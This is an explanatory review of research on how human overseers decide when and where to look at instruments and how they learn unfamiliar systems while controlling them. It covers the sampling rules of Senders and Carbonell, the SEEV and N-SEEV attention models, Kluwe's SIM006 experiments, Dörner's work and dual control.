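The 2W rule and the square-root rule differ because they serve different goals. The 2W rule gives the lowest checking rate that would let someone reconstruct the entire signal. It doesn't account for the effort of each check or the harm a missed change would do, so gauges on a coffee machine and a reactor get the same rate if they have the same bandwidth. Under the square-root rule, the overseer accepts some loss in order to check less often, and doubling the speed at which losses grow raises the checking rate by only about 40%.

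The square-root rule has its own restrictive assumptions. One is that every look reveals any problem and the overseer can correct it at once, so the expected loss starts again from zero. If a repair takes an hour, a look does not reset the loss. Another is that the loss rate keeps rising linearly. When a signal varies around a fixed average, uncertainty stops growing once the last reading is too old to help estimate the current value. If looking takes enough time or effort, the best policy can then be to set the controls for the average and never look.

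### Correlated signals, memory and the last reading

Both rules treat each signal separately, but in real systems one signal often helps predict another. If two signals have a correlation of 0.9, a reading of the first accounts for 81% of the variance in the second, so a perfect observer could give the second much less attention.

Senders and colleagues tested this by replacing the signal on one of the six dials with a mixture that had a correlation of 0.9 with the signal closest to it in speed. Only one of the five students noticed the connection. As a group, the students spent about 7% less time on the two dials than the researchers expected for independent signals. The researchers thought pilots would do better, because the links between aircraft instruments have physical causes that pilots understand. An overseer who relies on such a link has to remember that a fault can break it, as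 happened with the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island.

Forgetting is easier to add to the square-root rule, because it increases the expected loss after a look. If forgetting doubles r, the best interval becomes about 30% shorter. A display that shows a reading's recent history could reduce the need for these extra looks.

Leaving out the last reading is more serious, because both rules give the same interval whatever the overseer has just seen. Suppose a pressure has a standard deviation of 1 bar, and the limit is 2 bar above its average. An overseer who reads 1.5 bar above the average should look again sooner than one who reads the average.

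Senders and colleagues worked out how much sooner. Let ρ be the correlation between the pressure now and the pressure at a later time. It starts at 1 and falls towards zero. If the current reading is Y above the average, the best prediction for the later time is ρY, and the standard deviation around that prediction is √(1 − ρ²) bar. The overseer can wait until the prediction plus a safety margin reaches the limit. With a margin of three standard deviations, that happens when

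ρY + 3√(1 − ρ²) = 2

At that point, the chance that the pressure is above the limit is about one in 740. If the correlation falls exponentially, to 37% after ten minutes, an overseer who has just read the average can wait nearly three minutes before checking again. The wait drops to about 40 seconds after a reading 1 bar above the average and to 9 seconds after a reading 1.5 bar above it, so no fixed interval would suit all three readings.

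People adjust how often they look in this way, at least roughly. Bohnen, Leermakers and Venemans (1996), in *Sampling behavior in a four instrument monitoring task*, gave people four numerical signals to sample with a mouse. Bandwidth and the number of events on a signal affected sampling equally. Both mattered less when a reading needed more attention, for instance because it was close to the event region or changing quickly.

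The eye-tracking results of Eisma and colleagues fit this pattern but do not prove it. A student who looked at a pointer near its threshold might have remembered the last reading, or might have just noticed movement at the edge of their vision. Overseers who have to call up a reading, such as the valve opening in the warming tank, see no movement to prompt them. They have to decide when to look again based on the last reading and what they know about how fast the value can change.

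## Deciding where to look next

An overseer who knows how often to check each signal still has to choose which to check first when several are due at once. *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (Carbonell, 1966) compares a jet pilot's instruments to customers in a queue, because looking at one keeps the others waiting. The pilot looks at whichever instrument is riskiest to ignore at that moment, rather than taking them in order of arrival.

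### Carbonell's queue

Senders and colleagues gave the mathematics of the model in 1969. Each instrument has a cost, C, which is the harm that could follow if its reading passes a danger mark. It also has a probability, P, that the reading has passed the mark since the pilot last looked. The risk of ignoring the instrument is

C × P ÷ (1 − P)

and the risk of looking at nothing is the sum of these risks over all the instruments. A look takes one instrument's risk out of the sum, so the pilot should choose the instrument with the largest risk.

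Suppose the harm C in the warming tank is 100 units for an overflow and 1 for lukewarm water. If there is a 2% chance that the level has passed its limit, the risk of ignoring it is 100 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 2.0. The risk of ignoring the temperature is 1.0 when the chance of lukewarm water is 50%. At 70% it is 2.3, which is higher than the risk for the level, so the overseer should look at the thermometer. If the formula were C × P, the risk for the temperature could never exceed 1, and an overseer would not check it while the risk for the level stayed at 2. Dividing by 1 − P ensures that the overseer checks for even the less harmful problem once it has probably occurred.

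As in the earlier calculation for a pressure gauge, P depends on the last reading and on how long ago the pilot took it. For the gauge, uncertainty stopped growing once the last reading was too old to be useful, but Carbonell's model adds a term that keeps growing, to allow for forgetting and slow drift in the aircraft. The costs also change when the pilot goes from cruising to landing.

Senders and colleagues recorded the eye movements of three pilots flying a Link trainer, a type of flight simulator. They first tried to predict each instrument's share of the looks from its bandwidth alone. The correlation between predicted and actual shares ranged from 0.95 to −0.49, depending on the pilot and the phase of flight. The negative correlations all came from one pilot's final approach. The researchers inferred that he was controlling the aircraft so tightly that the instruments he attended to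 most hardly moved. The bandwidth of a controlled variable therefore partly reflects how well someone is controlling it, so it is a poor guide to how much attention the variable needs. The researchers expected people watching an automatic system to behave more like the monitors in the dial experiments than like this pilot.

Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968) reported in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation* that looks simulated with the queueing model correlated well with the eye movements of three pilots recorded in a trainer. Three pilots is a very small sample, though, and the model needs a cost for every instrument. Senders and colleagues mention that these costs can be set by adjusting them until the model matches the pilot. A close match would then be weaker evidence that pilots choose where to look in this way.

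### The four terms of SEEV

In Carbonell's model, a pilot decides where to look by calculating risks. Real people also look at things that flash, and avoid looking at things that are awkward to see. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe a model that includes both tendencies, called SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value). *Expectancy* is how likely the overseer thinks a signal is to show something new, and *value* is how much noticing a change in that signal matters to the overseer's goals.

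Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, print the formula as

P(AOI) = s\*S − ef\*EF + ex\*EX + v\*V

AOI stands for "area of interest", which can be a display, part of a display or a window. The capital letters on the right stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights that set how strongly each property affects the person's attention. Gore and colleagues built the formula into MIDAS, software that simulates people operating aircraft and other machines. An analyst using it scores the terms as follows.

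| Term | What it describes | Score in MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | How strongly an event catches the eye | From 1 for a change with no added brightness to 4 for repeated flashing |
| Effort (EF) | The work of moving attention there | The angle from the present point of gaze, divided by 90°, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Expectancy (EX) | How often something new appears there | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1 |
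| Value (V) | How much it matters to notice it | The importance of each task times the area's relevance to it, added up over the tasks |

Suppose avoiding collisions has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. If the front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5.

The formula's result is best thought of as a score, even though it is labeled a probability, because it can be above 1 or below 0. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, describe a probabilistic choice step that goes with the four terms. Operators look more often at a display with a higher score, but they still look at the others sometimes.

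### An example with three displays

Suppose the warming tank gets a bigger console. The water level is displayed 9° from where the overseer is looking, and the steam valve opening is displayed on a side panel 72° away. A message log 18° away has started flashing because a routine report has arrived. Salience has a weight of 0.1, because its scale runs up to 4, and every other term has a weight of 1.

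| Display | S | EF | EX | V | Full score | Without effort | Expectancy and value only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Valve opening | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | **1.5** | **1.5** |
| Message log | 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | **1.1** | 1.3 | 0.9 |

On the full score, the overseer is most likely to look at the message log, which matters least. The valve opening is the only one of the three that can warn of scale on the coil. It would rank first if the score left out effort, but it ranks last on the full score because it is so far to the side.

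A designer can reduce effort but not remove it. Moving the valve reading to within 9° of the overseer's usual point of gaze would raise its full score to 1.4, enough to rank it first even while the log is flashing. Stopping the log from flashing would help less. The log's score would drop to 0.7, but the overseer would then look at the water level, and the valve reading would still get no more attention than the log.

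Angle is also an incomplete measure of effort. A reading in the middle of the screen may take three menus to call up, but an analyst who measured only the angle would score its effort as zero.

### Which terms an ideal overseer would use

Byrne and Kirlik (2004) report in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment* that Wickens and his co-workers think only expectancy and value should guide where people look to do a task well. Both depend on knowledge of the system. Salience and effort pull people away from this ideal, although the pull should be weak in people with thorough training. The last column of the table therefore gives the ideal ranking, and where it differs from the full score, the display is likely to mislead its users.

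This seems right for salience, though a designer can make important events the salient ones, as alarms are meant to do. It is less convincing for effort, because every look takes some. By the square-root rule in the previous section, even an ideal overseer would look half as often at a signal that takes four times as much effort to inspect. Some of the effort term therefore belongs in the ideal rule, and overseers are at fault only when they avoid looking more than the effort justifies.

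Expectancy also poses a problem, because analysts using SEEV always substitute bandwidth for it. The tank's temperature barely changes for sixty days, so its bandwidth is close to zero, but an overseer who knows about scale should expect it to change soon after day 60. Gore and colleagues let the analyst set a different expectancy for each situation, which helps if the analyst knows what the overseer knows.

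### Adding or multiplying expectancy and value

Gore and colleagues add expectancy and value, and Wickens and colleagues also describe the four terms as additive. Byrne and Kirlik, writing five years earlier, print a version that multiplies them:

P(A) = sS − efEF + (exEX \* vV)

The additive and multiplicative versions differ most for a display that scores very low on either expectancy or value. A clock that shows the seconds changes constantly but has no value to the overseer of the tank. With an expectancy of 1 and a value of 0, it scores 1 if the terms are added and 0 if they are multiplied. The clock therefore competes with the water level for attention in the additive version, while the multiplicative version gives the overseer no reason to look at it. The multiplicative version is clearly better as advice, but that doesn't show which version better describes what people do.

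Byrne and Kirlik tested this with a four-dial task modelled on Senders's. Fifteen students each did eight five-minute trials a day for five days, pressing a key whenever a pointer entered an alarm zone. The dials differed in bandwidth and value. A catch earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the dial, and a miss or false alarm lost the same number. The researchers then tried to predict how long each student looked at each dial, once from the sum of bandwidth and value and once from their product. The sum gave the better prediction for all three groups of students, both early and late in training.

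This was an interim result, with only five students in each group. The additive model also had two weights to adjust while the product apparently had only one, although the additive model still did better on a measure that corrects for this. Every dial moved and was worth at least one point, so none was like the clock. The product may also have failed because it makes the fastest, most valuable dial 64 times as important as the slowest, least valuable one, and people spread their looks much more evenly. If losses grow in proportion to both speed and value, the square-root rule would suggest using the square root of the product, which gives a ratio of only 8. Byrne and Kirlik did not test that version, so their result is evidence against the plain product but not against every rule that multiplies speed and value.

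The same experiment showed what happens when bandwidth is a poor guide to trouble. In Senders's experiments, the fast dials also crossed the limit most often, so nobody could tell which of the two facts the students had learned. Byrne and Kirlik separated them by varying the correlation between bandwidth and the number of alarms, which was perfect for one group, 0.75 for another and 0.25 for the third. By the end of training, the 0.25 group had measurably stopped using bandwidth and was looking more at the valuable dials. The 0.75 group still used bandwidth and showed no measurable response to value. With groups this small, the difference may be chance, but people could find it harder to give up a cue that is usually right than one that is usually wrong.

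### Looking where uncertainty costs the most

*Eye Movements for Reward Maximization* (Sprague and Ballard, 2003) describes a computer science model that chooses where to look by estimating what each look is worth. It simulates a person walking along a pavement who has to stay on it, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. Each task needs information from a different place, and the walker can look at only one place at a time. While the walker looks at an obstacle, the estimate of where the pavement's edge lies becomes less certain. For each task, the model calculates how much reward the walker can expect to lose by acting on the uncertain estimate instead of an accurate one. It then directs the next look to the task with the largest expected loss. In the simulation, this method collected more reward than taking the tasks in rotation or at random.

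Sprague and Ballard's rule resembles Carbonell's, but differs when a look could not change what the person does. Suppose the overseer of the tank has already decided to drain it for cleaning. A water level near its limit would still be at the front of Carbonell's queue, but under Sprague and Ballard's rule it gets no look, because the overseer will drain the tank whatever the gauge shows. Sheridan's calculation of when a look is worthwhile would also exclude this one. Using Sprague and Ballard's rule requires knowing the rewards, the possible actions and how fast each estimate decays, and an overseer of a real plant rarely knows all three.

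Mary Hayhoe, Dana Ballard and their co-workers tested the idea with people driving in a virtual environment. In *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements in a virtual driving task* (Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), they asked drivers to follow another car at a set distance and hold an exact speed, and told them which task was more important. In some runs they also added random noise to the speed of the driver's own car, which made drivers less sure of it between looks. The noise made drivers watch the speedometer more closely, but only when holding the speed was the more important task.

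If people added uncertainty and importance, noise would have drawn extra looks in the driving experiment whichever task had priority. The driving result therefore favours multiplication, while Byrne and Kirlik's dial experiment favoured addition. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because noise in the speed differs from the bandwidth of a dial. People may well roughly add the two terms when everything on the panel matters somewhat, but ignore uncertainty about things that hardly matter. Multiplying is the safer choice for someone designing a monitoring routine, since the overseer is then never sent to check a signal just because it changes often.

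### How well SEEV predicts where pilots look

The usual test of SEEV compares the share of looking time it predicts for each area with the share an eye tracker records. Byrne and Kirlik summarise experiments by Wickens and his co-workers that used only expectancy and value to predict where trained pilots looked. The predictions accounted for about 80% of the variance in two of the experiments and about 95% in two others. Wickens and colleagues give figures of more than 90% for three studies of light aircraft and 75% for a Boeing 747 simulator. The two sets of figures are probably based on some of the same data.

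These figures are high, but the test is fairly easy. A cockpit has only a handful of areas, so a model that ranked the main flight instrument first and the side displays last would already do quite well. The analysts also ranked the areas by expectancy and value, because nobody had measured either on a proper scale. The lowest figure, 75%, comes from the 747, the most automated of these cockpits and the most like an overseer's console.

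A more serious objection is that a person's share of looking time does not determine what they notice. Suppose two overseers each give a warning lamp 10% of their time. One looks at it for a second in every ten seconds, and the other for a minute in every ten minutes. If the lamp comes on for 30 seconds, the first overseer is certain to look at it while it is lit, but the second has only a 15% chance of doing so. A model fitted to average shares would make the same predictions for both.

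### From looking to noticing

An extension called N-SEEV, with N for "noticing", addresses this objection by simulating individual looks. A simulated eye makes two moves a second around the cockpit, with SEEV determining where it goes. At some point an event with its own salience, expectancy and value appears, such as a light on the panel or an aircraft on the runway. The program records how long the eye takes to reach the event and counts it as missed if that takes more than 7.5 seconds. Running the simulation many times gives a miss rate.

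A simplified version of the model shows how the miss rate depends on the chance that each look lands on the event. In 7.5 seconds the eye makes 15 looks. If each independently has a 10% chance of landing on the event, the chance that all 15 miss it is 0.9 to the power of 15, or 21%. The miss rate rises to 46% at 5% per look and 86% at 1%. In the full model, the chance for each look depends on where the eye is at that moment and how conspicuous the event is.

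Wickens and colleagues compared N-SEEV with a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in their path or a warning light. Overall, the pilots missed 32% of these events, but the rate depended heavily on where the event was and whether anything odd had happened before.

| Unexpected event | Missed |
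|---|---|
| Outside the window, first surprise of the experiment | 50% |
| Outside the window, after an earlier surprise | 23% |
| In the cockpit, first surprise of the experiment | 41% |
| In the cockpit, after an earlier surprise | 41% |
| Outside, first surprise, with a "highway in the sky" | 55% |
| Outside, first surprise, without one | 33% |

A highway in the sky is a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path to fly along. It makes steering easier, but pilots look down at it so much that they see less of what is outside. Wickens and colleagues found that an earlier surprise made no difference inside the cockpit, which they had not expected. They suspected that the studies they compared differed in other ways too.

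The test simulated six conditions 1,000 times each: events outside and inside the cockpit, first and later surprises, and flying with and without the highway. Predicted and observed miss rates had a correlation of 0.73. Every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four of the six were within 7.

This is encouraging, since the model began as an account of routine scanning, but it is weak evidence. With only six points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten. The six points are also not independent, because two of the comparisons use the same observed rate, 23% for later surprises outside the window. Wickens and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit except that it best fit both an earlier experiment and the meta-analysis they were testing the model against.

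N-SEEV did worst at predicting the effect of surprise. An earlier odd event reduced misses of events outside the window by 27 percentage points, but the model predicted a reduction of only about 10. One reason may be that more of the first-surprise studies used the highway display. The researchers also suggest that people who have never seen anything go wrong differ in kind from people who think it unlikely, so lowering expectancy a little further does not capture the difference. If so, N-SEEV will overestimate how well people notice unexpected events in very reliable systems, whose overseers may go for years without a first surprise.

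Designers can still use the model to compare layouts before building them. Wickens and colleagues simulated a proposed procedure in which pilots watch a traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft. The model predicted that a lone pilot would miss 52% of very surprising events outside the window, and 83% if an engine failure narrowed the pilot's attention at the same time. Nobody had checked these figures against real pilots, and the model had made errors in the six test cases, so the rise from 52% to 83% is more useful than either number alone.

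N-SEEV also counts an event as noticed once the eye reaches it, so it addresses only half of the objection to average looking time. An overseer can look at a reading and not take it in, as Bainbridge observed of operators keeping logs. We can't tell from the meta-analysis how often this happened, because its miss rates include both pilots who looked at the event without registering it and pilots who never looked, and a better scanning pattern would help only the pilots who never looked.

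## Learning an unfamiliar system while having to control it

To apply SEEV or Carbonell's queue, an overseer has to know how often each signal changes and how much harm a missed change would do. An overseer who takes over an unfamiliar system knows neither, and usually has to keep it running while finding out. While the overseer studies one variable, others may drift, so learning about the system can temporarily make control worse.

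### Fifteen variables and eight places on the screen

*Modelling the process of complex system control* (Kluwe, Misiak and Haider, around 1990) describes experiments in which people had to learn an unfamiliar system while controlling it. The simulated system, SIM006, had 15 variables, and participants had to keep each one as close as possible to a reference value. The system moved in steps, or trials. On each trial, participants chose up to eight variables to display and could then raise or lower any of the 15, including those not displayed. The researchers set the limit of eight to study how people search for information.

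Displaying a variable did not use up a control input, but it took one of only eight places. Seeing the whole system once took two trials for someone who filled all eight places and four for someone who displayed only four variables at a time.

Participants worked through 200 trials, and the researchers analysed each person as a separate case. They scored control by how far a participant's inputs were from the ideal inputs that would have brought the system to its reference values. Everyone improved considerably, although individuals differed widely. SIM006 consisted of separate subsystems, and people had the most trouble with those whose variables moved a lot and affected each other strongly.

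Kluwe and his co-workers divided the learning into three stages. In *initial orientation*, participants found out what the system consisted of, and in *initial exploration*, they found out how it behaved. They concentrated on getting the size of each input right only in the last stage, *operating the system*. The system moved further from its reference values during the first two stages because participants put searching for information ahead of control. They learned the system in small portions and made few changes, which limited the number of effects they had to follow.

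One participant displayed an average of 6.8 variables and changed 1.5 of them per trial in trials 21 to 40. By trials 131 to 140, the averages were 8 and 4.1. The number displayed rose only slightly, partly because it could not go above eight, but the number changed almost tripled. They therefore displayed four or five variables for each one they changed early on, and only about two later.

Learning first is a reasonable plan in SIM006 because its rules never change, so whatever a participant learned in the first 40 trials was still true for the other 160. But showing that the early loss of control was worth it would require a comparison with people who concentrated on control from the first trial.

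### A program that chooses what to display

Carlo Misiak, one of the researchers, wrote a program that operates the same system. It works roughly as follows:

1. At the start, every variable has the same medium chance of selection, and the program picks variables from a randomly ordered list.
2. The program compares each displayed variable with its reference value. In one set of runs, it classed a variable as difficult if the gap was above 7, easy if it was below 3, and medium otherwise.
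3. It updates each variable's chance of selection, based on the present chance, the class and whether the variable was on the screen.
4. If several selection rules apply at once, a priority list decides between them, for example by putting difficult variables first.
5. The program chooses control inputs that should shrink the gaps.

The program displayed one variable that swung widely in four out of five trials. Another variable stayed close to its reference value, and the program stopped displaying it after a few trials, as the human participants tended to do.

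The rules in step 3 also restore the chances of easy variables, so the program eventually displays them again. Otherwise, it would keep treating a variable as easy because of an old reading. The student in Senders's experiment who stopped looking at a dead dial also risked relying on an old reading.

In four runs, the researchers varied how many variables the program could select. It displayed an average of 7.9 variables per trial in one run, 6.5 in another and 4.6 in the other two, and it controlled the system better when it displayed more. The people studied also improved as they monitored and changed more variables. However, the setting also affected how many variables the program corrected, so the runs do not show how much of the benefit came from watching more variables.

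The researchers also expected the program to perform better if it prioritized difficult variables. They varied the order in six runs of 20 trials each and found no difference in performance, although the program followed the order it was given. They suggested that the effect might be larger if the program could select more than four to seven variables. The order may also have made no difference because the rules for restoring chances brought every variable back within a few trials regardless.

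This is weak evidence against setting priorities. Six short runs could easily miss a modest effect, and the score gave every variable's deviations equal weight. In the warming tank, where an overflow is a hundred times as harmful as lukewarm water, the order of checks could matter much more.

To compare the program with the participant described above, the researchers adjusted its settings to that person's behaviour.

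| | Variables displayed per trial | Variables changed per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, trials 21–40 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Program, matched to those trials | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Participant, trials 131–140 | 8 | 4.1 |
| Program, matched to those trials | 8 | 4.0 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had told the program to display six or seven variables in the early trials, so it could hardly have differed much from 6.8. They had not directly set the program's control performance, which also followed the participant's closely. But in the early comparison, the program spread its looks and inputs over the 15 variables differently from the participant. A program can therefore match how well someone controls a system without matching what that person watches. This comparison involved only one person and very few runs.

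The program also had no information about how the variables affected each other and reacted only to the size of each gap. Kluwe and colleagues noted that this goes against the common assumption that people need to understand a system's structure to control it well.

### Dörner's town and the problem of hidden information

Kluwe's experiments belong to a line of research that the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner started in the 1970s. In Dörner's best-known study, participants acted as the all-powerful mayor of a simulated town called Lohhausen. Funke, in *Dealing with Dynamic Systems*, lists four things that Dörner thought people have to cope with in such tasks: many connected variables, a lack of transparency, variables that change by themselves, and goals that may conflict. Lack of transparency here means that some of the information a person needs is not available.

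In *The Process of Solving Complex Problems*, Fischer, Greiff and Funke (2012) point out that people have to generate information when a system lacks transparency and reduce it when the system is complex. A new overseer therefore has to ask for readings that are not on the screen and decide which of the available ones to ignore.

Dörner described several mistakes people make when they have to control a system they are still learning, notably in *On the Difficulties People Have in Dealing with Complexity* (1980). Some jumped from one topic to another without finishing any, which he called thematic vagabonding. Others concentrated on a single manageable topic and neglected the rest. People also tended to overlook side effects and to judge a growing problem by its current size instead of how fast it was growing.

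The first two errors limit what an overseer notices. An overseer who jumps between topics sees many variables but rarely checks any one often enough to spot a trend, while one who sticks to a single topic sees its trends but can miss a crisis elsewhere. Watching more variables, as in Kluwe's experiments, should therefore help only if the overseer returns to each one often enough to compare readings.

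Knowing about such errors does not necessarily prevent them. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, recalls that the Lohhausen study also tested training. One group received general information about strategies, another more concrete advice, and a third no training. The trained participants thought the sessions had helped, but they ran the town no better than the untrained group.

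Funke and Dörner disagreed about how to study people who are learning to control an unfamiliar system. Dörner illustrated his view with a story about green turtles from outer space that follow a simple program as they polish the insides of pipes. Scientists who average the turtles' behaviour over many situations can explain only a little of it, but a child who watches them for a long time works out the program. Funke replied that experiments can also test theories about processes, and that unstable results are a reason to design better experiments. He admitted that ten years of research had found only one stable phenomenon, a kind of breakdown when people have too much information.

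In Kluwe's work, averaging the participants' results could have hidden the three stages, but a few detailed cases cannot show how many people go through them.

### Changing one thing at a time

The usual advice for exploring a system is to change one input at a time and observe the result. According to *The Benefits of Staying Local* (Xiao and Bramley, 2026), Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak found in 1996 that this works well for dynamic systems because it makes wrong hypotheses easier to rule out.

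A system that Goode and Beckmann (2017), in *With a little help …*, used in an experiment shows why. It has three inputs, A, B and C, and three outputs, X, Y and Z:

next X = X + 0.8A + 0.8B

next Y = 0.8Y + 1.6A

next Z = 1.2Z − C

Suppose a person who does not know the equations starts by setting all the inputs to zero. If none of the outputs is zero, X will stay the same, Y will shrink by a fifth and Z will grow by a fifth, which shows what the system does when left alone. The person can then raise one input per trial. Raising only A produces an extra change in X and Y, raising only B affects X, and raising only C affects Z, so four trials are enough to find every connection.

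Someone who always raises A and B by the same amount will see X rise but can't learn which input is responsible, however many trials they run. For the same reason, no one could tell scale from cold inflow in the tank using valve readings alone.

Participants in Goode and Beckmann's experiment had 14 trials to explore this system, but only 3 of the 89 included in the analysis worked out its complete structure. The participants read the outputs from graphs without numbers, which made the task harder than it looks from the equations.

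Limited visibility makes this strategy much slower. Participants in Kluwe's experiments could see the effect of a change on only eight of the 15 variables at a time. To see its effect on the other seven, they would have to repeat the change, so testing all 15 variables would take 30 trials. If the rest of the system also drifted during each test, that would help explain why control suffered early on.

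An overseer who changes one input at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. If an output depends on A multiplied by B, an overseer who tests A while B is zero will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that A does nothing.

Xiao and Bramley studied how people control unfamiliar systems while still learning how they work. They recruited 36 students and analysed data from 32. Participants set two sliders to bring a third variable into a target band that moved from step to step. They did this for 40 steps with each of six systems. The sliders' effects on the variable were linear, exponential or quadratic, and were either added or multiplied. Average scores ranged from 23.3 hits out of 40 for the linear, additive system to 9.0 for the quadratic, multiplicative one.

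Every participant was classified as preferring to move one slider over moving both, but the test was lenient. Each slider had 301 positions, which gives 90,601 possible settings, and only 600 of these change exactly one slider. Anyone who moved a single slider significantly more than 0.66% of the time therefore counted as having the preference, even if they moved both on most steps.

The comparison of models is stronger evidence. The model that best matched people's choices included a penalty for each slider moved and assumed that people knew which settings would hit the target. A rival model with the same penalty fitted almost as well, but it assumed that people extrapolated in a straight line from their last two results. The evidence that people were cautious is therefore clearer than the evidence about how they represented the system.

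Straight-line guesses are safer for small adjustments because they are more accurate. Suppose the output is the square of the input, and the input is 10, where the output rises at a rate of 20 per unit. If the input increases by one unit, a straight line predicts a rise of 20, and the true rise is 21. If the input increases by five units, the line predicts a rise of 100, but the true rise is 125, so a change 5 times as big produces an error 25 times as big.

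People could also be cautious just to save effort. Xiao and Bramley say more research is needed to find out why moving both sliders is a burden to people.

### Learning by watching

Some overseers first learn a system by watching someone else, or the automation, run it. In an experiment by Funke and Müller, 32 students learned about an imaginary planet where the numbers of three kinds of creature affected the numbers of three others. Half could intervene, while each of the others only watched and saw exactly the same data as one of the interveners. After four blocks of seven trials, everyone had to bring the creatures to target numbers.

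Students who intervened controlled the planet better, but those who watched seemed to know more about how the creatures affected each other. The first group's better control may come partly from practice, since they had already used the controls for 28 trials. The experiment had only eight students in each combination of conditions, so it could detect only large effects. Osman reported a more favourable result for watching in *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008).

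Funke and Müller also asked half of the students to predict the system's next state before seeing it. These students scored 1.02 on the measure of knowledge, against 0.57 for the others. An overseer who mostly watches automation could do the same with little effort, by guessing a reading before calling it up. A wrong guess shows that the overseer was mistaken about something in the system.

### Whether knowing the structure improves control

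*Structural knowledge* means knowing which variables of a system affect which others, and how strongly. Goode and Beckmann's equations show how it could help. An operator who wants to hold Y at 40 needs to set A to 5, because Y would otherwise shrink by 8. But setting A to 5 also raises X by 4 on every trial. An operator who knows the structure sets B to −5, which cancels the effect on X without changing Y. Without that knowledge, the operator may lower A to correct X, which makes Y fall.

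Goode and Beckmann tested whether people can use such knowledge. They recruited 98 psychology students, of whom 89 finished. The students explored the system, then tried over seven trials to bring its outputs to target values. Those who had discovered more of the structure tended to choose inputs closer to the ideal ones, with a correlation of −0.34 between knowledge and error. The correlation alone does not show that knowledge improves control, because abler students might do better at both tasks.

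The researchers therefore showed a randomly chosen half of the students a video that explained the system's structure, and gave them a correct diagram to keep on the screen. The others kept the diagrams they had drawn. All the students then controlled the system for another seven trials, with new targets.

| | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Video and correct diagram | 13.9 | 10.2 |
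| Own diagram | 13.9 | 13.2 |

The first group improved by 3.4 points more than the second, on a scale that runs to 34, after adjustment for reasoning test scores. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the information caused the difference, although students with higher reasoning scores gained more from it. The correct diagram stayed on the screen, so the result applies as much to seeing the structure as to knowing it from memory.

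Exploring first seems to have added very little. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who received the explanation without exploring the system first had an average error of 10.3. The two groups came from different studies, but they were drawn from the same student population and did the same task.

Other experiments found no such benefit, or found it only after practice. In Süß's simulation of a shirt business with 24 variables, people who studied a diagram of the system learned more about its structure than people who explored it, but they managed the business no better.

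Complexity could explain the difference. *Determinants of the Control of Dynamic Systems* (Goode, 2011) varied how many relations a person had to consider at once to reach a single target. Small increases reduced performance to floor level, and with three relations, students could make little use of the information. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) compared the performance of 294 students across four systems. It concluded that the total number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty, and that the largest number of influences on any one output is more promising. A system with 15 variables might be manageable if each depends on only one or two others.

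Goode also found that people needed at least some structural knowledge to do better than random inputs. This seems to conflict with Misiak's program, which controlled SIM006 with none. A method that Beckmann and Goode call *ad hoc control* may explain this. The operator repeats an input that brought the system closer to its target and reverses one that took it further away. This should work best when each variable has its own control, as in SIM006. It is harder when one input affects two outputs, because the same change can bring one closer to its target and push the other away.

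People do not always show a clear benefit from experience with a system's structure. Davis, Bramley and colleagues (2018), in *A Causal Model Approach to Dynamic Control*, gave 30 people three connected sliders, only one of which they could move. The connections stayed the same for two 20-second rounds, while the target changed. Scores were not significantly better in the second round than in the first. The participants may have learned what they needed within the first few seconds, or they may have been reacting to the sliders without learning how they were connected.

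The best approach for an overseer probably depends on how the system's controls affect its variables. If each control mostly affects one variable, monitoring many variables and correcting large deviations from their targets can be enough at first. If controls have side effects, a diagram of the connections helps more than extra time to explore, provided the diagram is simple enough to use.

### Dual control

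Engineers have studied the conflict between learning and controlling since the 1960s under the name *dual control*. *Dual Control with Active Learning using Gaussian Process Regression* (Alpcan, 2011) explains that a controller in this situation should control the process as well as possible, but also disturb it a little to learn how it responds, so that it can control it better later. Raising the tank's target temperature by two degrees to check the thermometer is one such disturbance.

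Learning about a system conflicts with controlling it because good control produces little new information. If an operator keeps every reading exactly on target with the same inputs, the record doesn't show what other inputs would do. A large disturbance would reveal more, but it would move the system further from its target.

Alpcan's method scores each possible action for control and for information, then chooses the action with the best weighted total. It measures information as the reduction in uncertainty, using Shannon's unit, the bit. If two explanations of a fault are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. A test that makes one of them 90% likely reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the test provides 0.53 bits of information. Because exact calculations can take too long, Alpcan also proposes trying the action whose result is hardest to predict as a shortcut for gathering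 information.

Somebody still has to choose the weight, and so decide how much control to give up for each bit of information. A bit about a harmless variable also counts as much as a bit about a dangerous one. Sprague and Ballard's rule from the previous section avoids this problem by counting only information that could improve the rewards.

Alpcan considered systems that change too fast, or are too expensive to observe, for anyone to study them before controlling them. The controller has to keep learning about such a system while controlling it, as does an overseer whose plant ages or whose software changes.

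People seem to choose sensible moments to experiment. In *Strategic exploration in human adaptive control*, Schulz, Klenske and colleagues asked participants to steer a boat along a rewarding path while learning how their actions moved it. Participants explored more when mistakes mattered less, and practised the actions they would need later. An overseer could likewise try unfamiliar controls when the plant has plenty of safety margin, starting with those needed in an emergency.

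### How uncertainty guides the search

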